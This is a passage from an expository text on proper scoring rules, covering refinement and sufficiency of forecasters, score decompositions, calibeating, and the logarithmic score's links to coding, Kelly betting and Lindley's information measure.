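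The logarithmic rule has no such general tendency. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it ranks the wide forecast higher for normal, exponential and several other families of distributions, but the narrow one higher for the inverse gamma family. In real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, they also find that the logarithmic rule tends to rank wide forecasts higher, while the continuous ranked probability score tends to rank narrow ones higher. Their results for the quadratic and spherical rules differ from Machete's because Machete adds and subtracts the same amount of probability, whereas Buchweitz and colleagues stretch and squeeze the whole distribution by the same factor.

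### Ranking distributions by how informative they are

G(p), the expected score of an honest report, puts distributions in order from least to most informative.

Most rules in use treat all outcomes alike, so relabelling them doesn't change G. For a yes/no event, G is then symmetric around one-half. Since G is also strictly convex, it is lowest at one-half and rises towards both ends. All such rules therefore order probabilities the same way, ranking those further from one-half as more informative.

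With three outcomes this agreement breaks down. Compare (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (0.7, 0.15, 0.15):

| Distribution | Quadratic G | Spherical G | Logarithmic G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.500 | 0.707 | −0.693 |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | −0.465 | 0.731 | −0.819 |

The first distribution rules out an outcome, and the second makes one outcome clearly more likely than the others. The quadratic G rises with Σ p(j)², the chance that two independent draws from p give the same outcome. That chance is 50% for the first distribution and 53.5% for the second, so the second is more informative under the quadratic rule. It is less informative under the logarithmic rule, which gives more weight to ruling out an outcome.

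Rules that treat outcomes alike still rank some pairs of distributions the same way. If we average a distribution with a relabelled copy of itself, every such rule ranks the result as less informative, because G is strictly convex and has the same value for both copies. For example, averaging (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) with (0.15, 0.7, 0.15) gives (0.425, 0.425, 0.15), which ranks below both. Neither distribution in the table is an average of relabelled copies of the other, because averaging copies of the first can't produce the second's entry above 0.5, and averaging copies of the second can't produce the first's zero.

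A rule can treat outcomes differently, and this can change the order even for yes/no events. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, noted that the rules in use all had their lowest G at one-half, and developed asymmetric rules whose scores are easier to compare between situations. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecast of 10% only repeats the local frequency, whereas a forecast of 50% gives information about the particular day. One simple way to reflect this is to add 1.6 points to the quadratic score whenever it rains. G(x) becomes 2x² − 0.4x, which is lowest at 10%. A forecast of 50% now ranks above one of 10%, the reverse of the usual order.

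The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it leaves every divergence unchanged. For each truth, the reports therefore keep the order they had under the ordinary quadratic rule, even though the order of distributions by G is different. Conversely, the quadratic and spherical rules rank distributions in the same order by G, since both values of G rise with Σ p(j)², but they can rank reports differently. If the true chance of rain is 70%, reports of 60% and 80% tie under the quadratic rule, while the spherical rule ranks 80% higher.

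### Effective rules

Strict propriety gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs, but they can't always do so. A form might accept only bell curves from someone whose beliefs are lopsided. We might then want the rule to give the best expected score to the available forecast nearest their beliefs. Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, calls a rule effective for a given metric if, for every truth p, the expected score S(q; p) strictly falls as the distance between the forecast q and p grows. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical distributions, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance by way of a third distribution.

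The quadratic rule is effective for straight-line distance, because its divergence is the square of that distance. For the spherical rule, Machete uses the straight-line distance between the two forecast vectors after scaling each to length one. The smaller the angle between q and p, the shorter this distance and the higher the expected score.

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports that Friedman conjectured, and Nau proved, that the logarithmic rule is not effective for any metric. The logarithmic divergence is not a metric because it differs in the two directions, but that alone doesn't rule out some other metric that gives the same rankings. Three distributions are enough to rule one out. Let A be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), B be (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and C be (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which are the same three numbers in rotation. The table gives the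 logarithmic divergences.

| Truth | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.757 | 0.566 |
| B | 0.566 | 0 | 0.757 |
| C | 0.757 | 0.566 | 0 |

If the truth is A, reporting C loses less expected score than reporting B, so an effective rule's metric would have to put A closer to C than to B. By the second row, B would have to be closer to A than to C, and by the third, C would have to be closer to B than to A. If AB is the distance between A and B, and AC and BC are defined likewise, then AC is less than AB, AB is less than BC, and BC is less than AC, which is impossible. The only property of a metric used here is that distance is the same in both directions. Under the quadratic and spherical rules, the three distances are equal, and the reports tie in each row.

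Whether this counts against the logarithmic rule depends on what effectiveness adds to strict propriety. Effectiveness was appealing because expected scores should rise as a report gets closer to the forecaster's belief, but under every strictly proper rule they already rise when the report moves in a straight line towards that belief. Nau argues that effectiveness instead adds a transitivity property, and that this is hard to justify as a requirement on behaviour. Under this property, the first two rows of the example would require someone who believes C to rank A above B.

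This differs from the usual requirement that one person's preferences be transitive. Every scoring rule, including the logarithmic rule, meets that requirement, because a forecaster with a fixed belief ranks reports by their expected scores, which are numbers. Nau's objection therefore seems right, since the three rows of the table belong to people with three different beliefs, and it is hard to see why the first two people's preferences should constrain the third's.

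Effectiveness also doesn't determine which available forecast is nearest, because rules can be effective for different metrics, as the quadratic and spherical rules are. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and can report only 61% or 80%. The expected quadratic score is higher for 61%, but the expected spherical score is higher for 80%.

Some natural metrics have no effective rule. Nau shows this for the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and for the largest single difference. The reports (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.35, 0.40) show why the first metric has none. If the truth is (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), the absolute differences add up to 0.8 for both reports, and the two sums remain equal if the truth changes slightly in any direction. An effective rule would have to give the reports equal expected scores throughout a small region of truths. But the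 difference between their expected scores is linear in the truth, so if it is zero throughout a region, it is zero everywhere. The reports would then have equal expected scores even when one of them was the truth, so the rule would not be strictly proper.

### Order-sensitivity for point forecasts

Similar questions arise for point forecasts, which give a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as its mean or median. The counterpart of a strictly proper rule is a strictly consistent scoring function, under which only the true value has the best expected score. Fissler and Ziegel call a scoring function order-sensitive if any forecast between the true value and a second forecast has an expected score at least as good as the second's. Strict consistency guarantees this for the mean, by the same proof as for probability forecasts, and also for forecasts of several means at once.

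However, a strictly consistent score does not always rank forecasts by how close they are to the correct one. For example, a forecast of the mode, the most likely value, can be given one point if it is exactly right and nothing otherwise. Suppose a quantity equals 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The mode is 1, so a forecast of 2 is closer to it than a forecast of 3, but the forecast of 3 has the higher expected score, 0.4 compared with 0.1.

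Fissler and Ziegel also study a counterpart of effectiveness, in which the expected score depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true value and gets worse as that distance grows. For the mean, squared error is essentially the only scoring function with this property. For the median and other quantiles, they prove under technical conditions that no scoring function has it if the possible distributions include all mixtures and shifts of one another. But absolute error has it for the median if every possible distribution is symmetric and has a single median.

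## Can forecasters be ranked without choosing a scoring rule?

Some pairs of forecasters rank in the same order under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the order of other pairs depends on the rule. We can tell the two cases apart using a concept called refinement, at least for calibrated forecasters of the same events.

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a forecaster of rain by two functions. The first, f(x), is the fraction of days on which the forecast is x. The second, r(x), is the fraction of those days on which it rains. The forecaster is calibrated if r(x) = x for every forecast x they use. These fractions can be long-run frequencies, frequencies over a limited number of days, or the probabilities of someone judging the forecaster.

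A calibrated forecaster's forecasts average out to the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Conversely, any distribution of forecasts with that average could come from a calibrated forecaster. Comparing calibrated forecasters therefore means comparing distributions with the same mean. Calibration alone shows little skill, since someone who forecasts the base rate every day is also calibrated.

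### Refinement

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Forecaster A says 10% on half of the days and 90% on the rest, while forecaster B says 20% on half and 80% on the rest. Both are calibrated. Someone who hears only A can imitate B by adding noise. When A says 90%, the imitator says 80% with probability 7/8 and 20% with probability 1/8. When A says 10%, the imitator swaps these two probabilities. On days when the imitator says 80%, it rains with frequency 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the imitation is calibrated too.

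A is at least as refined as B if noise of this kind can turn A's forecasts into B's. Formally, there must be probabilities h(y | x) of saying y when A says x such that, for every y,

Σ h(y | x) f_A(x) = f_B(y) and Σ h(y | x) x f_A(x) = y f_B(y),

where the sums run over A's forecasts x. The first equation gives the imitation the right mix of forecasts, and the second makes it calibrated. Without the second, anyone could imitate a perfect forecaster by tossing a coin and saying 0% or 100%. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, likens the noise to a noisy channel and stresses that the imitation matches B's statistical properties, not B's forecast on any given day.

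A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at least as refined as every other calibrated forecaster. A calibrated forecaster who always gives the base rate is the least refined. If the base rate is not an allowed forecast, the least refined calibrated forecaster uses only the allowed values just below and just above it. For example, if the base rate is 34% and forecasts must be multiples of 10%, that forecaster says only 30% or 40%.

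Refinement is a case of sufficiency, an idea the statistician David Blackwell used in 1951 and 1953 to compare experiments. An experiment here is an observation whose probabilities depend on some unknown fact. One experiment is sufficient for another if adding noise to its results reproduces the other's probabilities whatever the fact is. If we treat a forecast as the result of an experiment on whether it will rain, A is sufficient for B when the same noise, added to A's forecasts, reproduces the frequencies of B's forecasts on rainy days and on dry days separately. If μ is the base rate, a calibrated forecaster says x on a fraction x f(x)/μ of rainy days and (1 − x) f(x)/(1 − μ) of dry days. Dividing the second equation above by μ gives the condition for rainy days, and subtracting it from the first and dividing by 1 − μ gives the condition for dry days. Refinement and sufficiency are therefore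 equivalent for calibrated forecasters.

### Equivalent tests

Nobody has to search for suitable noise, because several tests need only the two distributions of forecasts. For calibrated forecasters of the same yes/no events, A is at least as refined as B exactly when any one of these conditions holds:

- Convex functions: for every continuous convex function g, the average of g(x) over A's forecasts is at least as large as over B's.
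- Second-order stochastic dominance: for every c between 0 and 1, the average of max(c − x, 0) is at least as large for A as for B. This average is the area under the cumulative distribution of forecasts from 0 to c.
- Lorenz curves: A's curve is nowhere above B's. The height of the curve at u is the share of the total of all forecasts that comes from the lowest fraction u of them.

Economists use Lorenz curves to measure income inequality, and a curve closer to the diagonal is usually considered better. Krämer and Neumärker (2016) point out in *Comparing Default Predictions in the Rating Industry for Different Sets of Obligors* that this preference is reversed when comparing forecasters, because more unequal forecasts are more informative.

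To show that the tests agree, we first derive the convex-function test from the noise test. Dividing the second equation by f_B(y) shows that A's forecasts average y on the days when the imitator forecasts y. Because g is convex, the average of g over A's forecasts on those days is at least g(y). Averaging over all y gives the convex-function test.

To prove the converse, suppose no noise can turn A's forecasts into B's. The patterns produced by applying noise to A's forecasts form a convex set, because mixing two kinds of noise gives another kind. B's pattern lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates the two. The surface's coefficients can serve as payoffs u(y, rain) and u(y, dry), under which B's pattern has a higher average payoff than any pattern made from A's forecasts.

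Now think of each y as an action. A person who believes the chance of rain is x and picks the best action expects

g(x) = max over y of x u(y, rain) + (1 − x) u(y, dry).

The function g is convex because at each point it equals the highest of several straight lines. Its average over A's forecasts is the most that anyone can earn from them. B's pattern earns more than that, and choosing the best action after each of B's forecasts earns at least as much as the pattern does. So g has a higher average for B than for A, and the convex-function test fails.

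The expected payoff from acting on a forecast is always a convex function of the forecast, as it was in Haim's decision problems. By the same argument, A is therefore at least as refined as B exactly when hearing A gives everyone at least as high an expected payoff as hearing B, whatever decision they face.

The other two tests are equivalent to the first. The convex-function test implies dominance because max(c − x, 0) is convex. Conversely, dominance implies the convex-function test because any continuous convex function is a straight line plus a weighted mixture of functions of this form. The straight line has the same average for both forecasters, since their forecasts have the same mean. For the Lorenz curve L, the average of max(c − x, 0) is the largest value of cu − μL(u) over all fractions u. A lower curve therefore gives a higher average at every c, and the converse holds because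 the relation can be inverted.

DeGroot and Fienberg also list simpler conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. For example, A is at least as refined as B if A uses each forecast strictly between 0% and 100% no more often than B does. Stephen Vardeman and Glen Meeden found that it is also enough if, for every x, A's forecasts on rainy days exceed x at least as often as B's do. The matching condition for dry days, that A's forecasts exceed x no more often than B's do, is also sufficient on its own.

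### A pair that refinement can't rank

A still forecasts 10% or 90%, but B now forecasts 0%, 50% or 100% with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both are calibrated, and the base rate is ½.

A cannot imitate B, because no mixture of days with a 10% or 90% chance of rain produces a set of days on which it never rains. B cannot imitate A either. To say "10%" on half of all days, B would have to combine the 0% days, which make up 30% of the total, with enough 50% days to make up the other 20%. It would then rain on 20% of those days, not 10%. B can therefore imitate the forecaster who said 20% and 80%.

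For example, a farmer can pay c to protect a crop and prevent a loss of 1 if it rains, and does so whenever the forecast probability of rain is above c. Compared with never protecting the crop, a calibrated forecast of x saves the farmer x − c on average if x is above c, and nothing otherwise. The table gives the average saving V(c) and what the farmer could save by relying on the base rate.

| Cost c | Base rate only | With A | With B |
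|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.430 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

If protection costs 0.1, A's forecasts are worthless to the farmer, because A never gives a chance of rain below 10%, and at 10% or more protecting the crop is at least as good as leaving it unprotected. B's forecasts of 0% let the farmer skip protection on days when it certainly won't rain. If protection costs 0.5, A gives useful guidance every day, while B gives none on 40% of days. Farmers with costs between 0.25 and 0.75 prefer A, and those with costs outside that range prefer B.

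Refinement is therefore only a partial ordering. It cannot rank two forecasters when some users would be better off with one and some with the other.

### How a scoring rule completes the order

A strictly proper rule ranks every pair of calibrated forecasters by the average

m = E[G(x)] = Σ f(x) G(x),

where G is the rule's expected score function from the earlier sections. Since the forecaster is calibrated, m is also their long-run average score. DeGroot describes it as the score you expect an expert to get before you hear their forecast. The rule serves here to measure quality rather than to encourage honesty, and DeGroot and Fienberg see little reason to think that forecasters try to maximise their scores anyway.

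Ranking forecasters by m never contradicts refinement. If A is at least as refined as B, then A's forecasts average y over the days when the imitation of B gives the forecast y. G is strictly convex, so the average of G over those days is greater than G(y) unless A forecasts exactly y on all of them. So m is greater for A unless the noise leaves every forecast unchanged, in which case A and B have identical distributions of forecasts. Because m is a number, it also ranks the pairs that refinement leaves unranked.

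In the last example, the quadratic rule ranks A above B, with m = −0.18 for A and −0.20 for B. If the rule counts only one of the two squared terms, these become expected losses of 0.09 and 0.10. The spherical rule also ranks A first, with 0.906 for A and 0.883 for B. The logarithmic rule ranks B first, with −0.277 for B and −0.325 for A, because B's forecasts leave less expected entropy.

The farmer's savings explain the disagreement. Where G is smooth, the difference in m is

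m_A − m_B = ∫ G″(c) [V_A(c) − V_B(c)] dc,

so a rule is a weighting of farmers with different costs. Under the quadratic rule's equal weights, A's advantage in the middle outweighs B's at the ends. The logarithmic rule gives much more weight to the ends, where B has the advantage.

Whether strictly proper rules agree on how to rank A and B depends on how often B says 50%. Let w be the fraction of days on which B says 50%, with 0% and 100% sharing the rest equally. If w is at most 0.2, B is more refined than A and wins under every strictly proper rule. At w = 0.2, for instance, someone who sees only B's forecasts can imitate A by saying 10% when B says 0%, 90% when B says 100%, and tossing a coin between 10% and 90% when B says 50%. Between 0.2 and 0.36, B still wins under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, but A wins under some other strictly proper rule. Between 0.36 and 0.469,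 A wins under the quadratic rule and B wins under the logarithmic rule. Above 0.469, A wins under both, but A wins under every strictly proper rule only if B says 50% every day.

In general, if refinement leaves two forecasters unranked, some two strictly proper rules disagree about which is better. If A is not at least as refined as B, some convex function has a higher average for B. Adding a small enough multiple of x² makes that function strictly convex and keeps B's average higher, so the result is the G of a strictly proper rule that favours B. If B is also not at least as refined as A, the same argument gives a rule that favours A. Refinement therefore gives exactly the rankings on which all strictly proper rules agree.

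### Splitting the average score

Real forecasters are rarely calibrated exactly. When they say x, it rains with frequency r(x), so their average score is Σ f(x) S(x; r(x)). The identity S(q; p) = G(p) − D(p, q) splits this into two parts:

average score = Σ f(x) G(r(x)) − Σ f(x) D(r(x), x).

The first sum is the refinement part, which measures how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones, regardless of the probabilities the forecaster attaches to them. The second sum is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster and, under a strictly proper rule, positive for anyone else. Meteorologists knew this split for the quadratic rule from work in the 1960s and 1970s, and DeGroot and Fienberg prove that it holds for every proper rule.

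Suppose a forecaster says 10% and 90% equally often, and it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. Under the quadratic score, the refinement part is −0.32 and the calibration loss is 0.02, so the average score is −0.34. Under the logarithmic score, the refinement part is −0.5004 and the calibration loss is 0.0444, so the average score is −0.5448.

Anyone who knows this forecaster's record can do better without knowing any meteorology, by saying 20% whenever the forecaster says 10%, and 80% whenever the forecaster says 90%. This recalibration removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement part unchanged. If the allowed forecasts don't include r(x), DeGroot and Fienberg choose the allowed value with the best expected score and call the result "almost well-calibrated".

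DeGroot and Fienberg state that the split also works with more than two outcomes. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives it and separates out the difficulty of the events. Let q be the forecast, now a list of probabilities, let r be the list of outcome frequencies on the occasions with that forecast, and let r̄ be the overall frequencies. Then

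average score = G(r̄) + E[D(r, r̄)] − E[D(r, q)].

The last term is the earlier calibration loss, and the first two add up to the refinement part E[G(r)]. They can be separated by considering a forecaster who always gives r̄. This forecaster's expected score is linear in the truth, so S(r̄; r) averages to S(r̄; r̄) = G(r̄), and E[G(r)] exceeds this by the average of D(r, r̄). Bröcker calls −G(r̄) the uncertainty, E[D(r, r̄)] the resolution and E[D(r, q)] the reliability term. Under the quadratic score, the overconfident forecaster above has an expected score of −0.5 + 0.18 − 0.02 = −0.34.

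The uncertainty term depends only on the events, so it cancels when comparing two forecasters of the same events. Refinement doesn't apply when the events differ, but Krämer and Neumärker extend it to calibrated forecasters of loan defaults who rate different borrowers. They require forecaster A's Lorenz curve to be nowhere above forecaster B's, and A's base rate to be on the same side of ½ as B's and at least as close to it. A then does at least as well as B on skill scores derived from the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules, with the base-rate forecast as the reference.

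In their example, A's borrowers default at a rate of 11% and B's at 10%. A's plain quadratic score is slightly worse than B's (−0.174 against −0.172 on the two-term scale) because A's events are harder to predict, but A's quadratic skill score is much better (0.111 against 0.044).

Refinement also extends to more than two outcomes, with the same definition by noise and the same convex-function test. Dominance and Lorenz curves rely on forecasts that lie along a line, and DeGroot and Fienberg found no equally simple replacement, though they note that linear programming can establish whether suitable noise exists. A forecaster who is more refined about rain, snow and dry weather is also at least as refined about any grouping, such as dry or not dry. DeGroot and Fienberg could not say when rankings for all such groupings imply a ranking for the full forecast.

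### Forecasters who are not calibrated

Sufficiency doesn't require calibration. A is sufficient for B if adding noise to A's forecasts can reproduce the distribution of B's forecasts on rainy days and on dry days. Bröcker proves that A's resolution is then at least as high as B's under every strictly proper rule. A's potential score, the term *Forecast sufficiency and scoring rules* (Bröcker, 2011) uses for the score a forecaster would have without calibration loss, is also at least as good as B's.

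Sufficiency describes how useful forecasts are to people who know how to interpret them, so one forecaster's forecasts can be sufficient for another's and still score worse. If a forecaster gives a 0% chance of rain before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one, these forecasts are sufficient for anyone else's, because reversing them gives perfect forecasts. Yet their average quadratic score is −2, the lowest possible, while someone who says 50% every day gets −0.5.

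Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, considers people who take the forecasts at face value and compares how well they would do across all decisions between two actions. The farmer is again an example. With an uncalibrated forecaster, the average saving is

V(c) = Σ f(x) (r(x) − c), summed over the forecasts x above c,

which can be negative. A farmer with a cost of 0.85 who trusts the overconfident forecaster will pay for protection on the "90%" days. It rains on only 80% of them, so the farmer loses 0.025 a day on average.

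The earlier formula for the difference between two forecasters also holds with their average scores in place of m, so A scores at least as well as B under every proper rule exactly when V_A(c) is at least V_B(c) for every cost c. V is a straight line between neighbouring forecasts, so it is enough to compare V_A and V_B on both sides of each forecast that A or B uses. *Evaluating probability forecasts in terms of refinement and strictly proper scoring rules* (Krämer, 2006) gives an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for one forecaster's record to beat another's under all strictly proper rules. If two calibrated forecasters predict the same events, the one whose Lorenz curve is nowhere above the other's scores at least as well under all of these rules.

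A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average score at every threshold, and two forecasters' curves can cross by chance when the record is short. Barendse and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, develop statistical tests for comparing forecasts over a range of scoring rules, including comparisons that use Murphy diagrams.

### Why more data does not settle the order

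Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, identifies three conditions under which all proper scoring rules rank two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must have all the information the other has, both must use models of the right form, and neither model may contain errors from estimating its parameters. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the rule, even with unlimited data for comparing the forecasters, because these results are about expected scores.

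Refinement explains why these conditions work. A forecaster who meets the last two conditions reports the true probability given their information, and is therefore calibrated. If A also knows everything B knows, A's forecasts average y on the days when B says y. The same relation holds between a forecaster and a noisy imitation, so A is at least as refined as B.

A and B in the unranked example can both be ideal forecasters with different information. A might have an instrument that gives a fairly good indication every day, while B's gives a definite answer on some days and no information on others. Patton constructs a similar case for forecasts of a mean. One forecaster sees a shock that is equally likely to raise or lower the quantity by 1. The other sees whether a crisis, which has a probability of 5%, will lower it by 5. Scoring functions that put more weight on low values favour the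 forecaster who sees the crisis coming, and those that put enough weight on high values favour the other. All of these functions give the true mean the best expected score.

The other two conditions matter even when one forecaster has all the information the other has. Patton simulates a series in which each value depends on the previous five and fits models to the most recent 36 observations. A model that uses all five earlier values has the right form but more parameters to estimate than a model that uses two. The larger model scores better under squared error and similar scoring functions, but the smaller one scores better under functions that weight high or low values much more heavily. The scoring function also changes the ranking of two crude forecasts that require no estimation, one that repeats the last value and one that averages the last two.

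These outcomes are possible but not certain. Patton shows, for example, that calibrated forecasts of a mean keep their order across one large family of scoring functions if the forecasts and the outcome all follow bell curves, even when the forecasters have different information. Refinement again explains this. A wider bell curve can be made by adding noise to a narrower one with the same centre, so the forecaster whose forecasts vary more is more refined.

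### What carries over from one rule to another

Of the two parts of the average score, the calibration loss depends less on the choice of rule. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that if a proper rule has bounded scores, then

calibration loss under the rule ≤ M √(quadratic calibration loss),

where M bounds the distance between the lists of scores the rule gives to any two forecasts. Forecasts whose quadratic calibration loss shrinks to zero therefore become calibrated under every bounded proper rule.

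To prove the bound, let s(q) be the list of scores that report q gets for each outcome. The divergence D(p, q) is then ⟨s(p) − s(q), p⟩. Replacing the last p with p − q never decreases this, because someone who believes q doesn't expect to gain by reporting p. So D(p, q) is at most M times the distance between p and q. The average distance between frequencies and forecasts is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is the quadratic calibration loss. If the scores also change by at most M times the change in the forecast, the bound improves to M times the quadratic calibration loss, without the square root.

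The result fails for the logarithmic rule, which is unbounded. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain on days when it rains one time in a thousand has a quadratic calibration loss of 0.000002 but an infinite logarithmic calibration loss.

Even bounded scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster has the better refinement score. Foster and Hart give an example with ten periods in which the event happens five times. One forecaster says 20% five times and 80% five times. The other says 50% six times, 0% twice and 100% twice. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their losses differ only in refinement. The second forecaster has the lower loss under the quadratic rule (0.30 against 0.32), but the first has a slightly lower loss under the spherical rule (0.1754 against 0.1757).

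Foster and Hart say that a forecaster "calibeats" a rival by scoring at least as well as the rival would after recalibration. In the example, the second forecaster calibeats the first under the quadratic rule but not under the spherical one. A stronger condition requires the forecaster to be calibrated on the days when they say x and the rival says y, for every x and y. The rival's forecast then adds no information to theirs, so they score at least as well as the recalibrated rival under every bounded proper rule. The second forecaster fails this condition, because the event never happens when they say 50% and the first forecaster says 20%. DeGroot gave a similar example, in which two calibrated experts are each uncertain but their forecasts together determine the outcome.

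## Why does the logarithmic score measure information?

The logarithmic rule is one of many strictly proper rules, but it is the only one whose scores for the parts of a question add up to the score for the whole. A difference in logarithmic score can therefore be read as a number of binary digits in a message, or as the growth of a gambler's money.

### Surprise and code length

The surprise of outcome j under forecast q is −ln q(j), which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. It is zero for an outcome the forecaster was sure of, and each halving of the probability adds ln 2, or about 0.693. With base-2 logarithms, each halving adds 1, and the unit is the bit. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat, about 1.443 bits.

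If outcomes follow p, the expected surprise of report q is

−Σ p(j) ln q(j) = −Σ p(j) ln p(j) + Σ p(j) ln(p(j)/q(j)).

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of p, which no forecaster of the event can avoid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from the error in the report.

To see what a bit measures, suppose a weather station sends one of four messages each day. "Sunny" has probability 1/2, "cloudy" 1/4, and "rain" and "snow" 1/8 each. The station could use the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. Their lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits equal the surprises of the four outcomes in bits. The average length is 1.75 digits, equal to the entropy, and no code in which no word begins another has a shorter average.

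Suppose the four kinds of weather are in fact equally common. The same code averages 2.25 digits a day, while a code with two digits for every message would average 2. The extra 0.25 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the true probabilities and those the code was designed for.

Code words have whole numbers of digits, so their lengths can match the surprise exactly only when the probabilities are powers of one-half. But a station can bring the average length per day as close to the expected surprise as it likes by encoding long runs of days together. A forecaster's total logarithmic score, in bits and with its sign reversed, is therefore essentially the length of the record of what happened, written in a code built from their forecasts, and the better of two forecasters is the one whose code gives the shorter record.

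### Betting against a bookmaker

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly looked for a meaning of Shannon's quantities that didn't depend on codes. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything on each game, doubling the money each time.

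Suppose instead that the wire is right 80% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but one wrong tip ruins the gambler, and the chance of surviving ten bets is only 11%. A gambler who always bets a fraction f of the money has a long-run growth rate, in bits per bet, of

0.8 log₂(1 + f) + 0.2 log₂(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.6, where it is 0.278 and the money grows by about 21% per bet. By Shannon's theorem, 0.278 bits per digit is also the highest rate at which a line that garbles one digit in five can carry messages with almost no errors.

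The link to scoring rules is clearest when the gambler spreads the whole bank over the outcomes, with a share q(j) on outcome j. Let the bookmaker pay 1/r(j) for each unit staked on j, where the numbers r(j) add up to one, so that the bookmaker takes no cut. If j happens, the bank is multiplied by q(j)/r(j). The logarithm of this multiplier is ln q(j) − ln r(j), so, as MacKay points out, it is the gambler's logarithmic score minus the bookmaker's. Its expected value under the true probabilities p is

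D(p, r) − D(p, q).

The gambler makes money in the long run if q has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, p, than the bookmaker's r. The growth rate is highest at q = p whatever r is, so the best shares don't depend on the odds.

For example, if the chance of rain is 70% and the odds are even, a gambler who divides the bank 70 to 30 between rain and no rain sees it grow by 8.6% per bet in the long run. A 60 to 40 split grows it by 6.3%, and a 90 to 10 split loses 6.9% per bet, even though it favours the more likely outcome. MacKay notes that gamblers often bet only a fixed fraction of Kelly's amount, because overestimating one's advantage is so costly. In this setting, a score of minus infinity means that the gambler put nothing on the outcome that occurred and is bankrupt.

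The logarithm enters Kelly's argument because each bet multiplies the gambler's bank, and the logarithms of the multipliers add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly did not assume that money has logarithmic value to the gambler. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife allows a one-dollar bet each week but no reinvestment of the winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At even odds this is the linear rule from the first section, under which a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Interpreting the logarithmic score in terms of money therefore depends on reinvestment. The interpretation also becomes less direct when the bookmaker takes a cut, since the gambler may then do better to hold some money back.

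### Scoring a forecast whole or in steps

A forecast of two things, x and y, gives a probability to every pair. By the definition of conditional probability, q(x, y) = q(x) q(y | x), and therefore

ln q(x, y) = ln q(x) + ln q(y | x).

An organiser can score the pair as a single outcome, or score x first and then score y using the forecaster's probabilities given x. The total logarithmic score is the same either way, and also if the organiser scores y first and then x given y.

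The quadratic score fails this test. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, give probabilities of rain for Saturday and Sunday, and it rains on both days. A gave 50% for each day, while B gave 90% for Saturday and 35% for Sunday. Both treated the days as independent, so A gave a 25% chance of rain on both days and B gave 31.5%. The next table compares the sum of the two daily scores with the score for the weekend as a single event with four outcomes.

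| Forecaster | Logarithmic: in steps | Logarithmic: whole | Quadratic: in steps | Quadratic: whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.000 | −0.750 |
| B | −1.155 | −1.155 | −0.865 | −0.817 |

With the same forecasts and the same weather, the quadratic rule ranks B ahead if the organiser scores the days separately and A ahead if the weekend is scored as a whole. Both methods are strictly proper, so neither gives the forecasters a reason to misreport.

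MacKay calls the logarithmic score the only one that respects conditional probability in this way. If a rule's score is a continuous function f of the probability given to what happened, additivity requires f(ab) = f(a) + f(b) for all probabilities a and b, and only multiples of the logarithm satisfy this.

### What an experiment is worth

The same quantities can measure how much an experiment is likely to teach us. Let θ be something unknown, such as the most effective dose of a drug, and let y be the data from an experiment. Someone starts with a prior distribution for θ and, after seeing y, updates it to a posterior distribution by Bayes' rule. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, defined the information that the experiment provides as the expected fall in entropy from prior to posterior:

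I(θ; y) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)].

Here H is Shannon entropy and the average is over the possible data. This quantity is the mutual information between θ and y.

Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. According to *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026), he offered the measure as a criterion for comparing designs, not as a utility. Savage, and later Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, took the separate approach of choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. That approach requires a utility function, but scientists seldom know clearly how much their results are worth. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) showed that Lindley's criterion is a special case of maximising expected utility.

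1. Treat the scientist's decision as the choice of a distribution q to report for θ. The utility u(q, θ) depends on the report and the true value, so it is a scoring rule.
2. Require u to be strictly proper, so that the scientist does best by reporting the posterior.
3. Require u to be local, meaning that it depends on q only through q(θ), the probability or density that the report gives to the true value.
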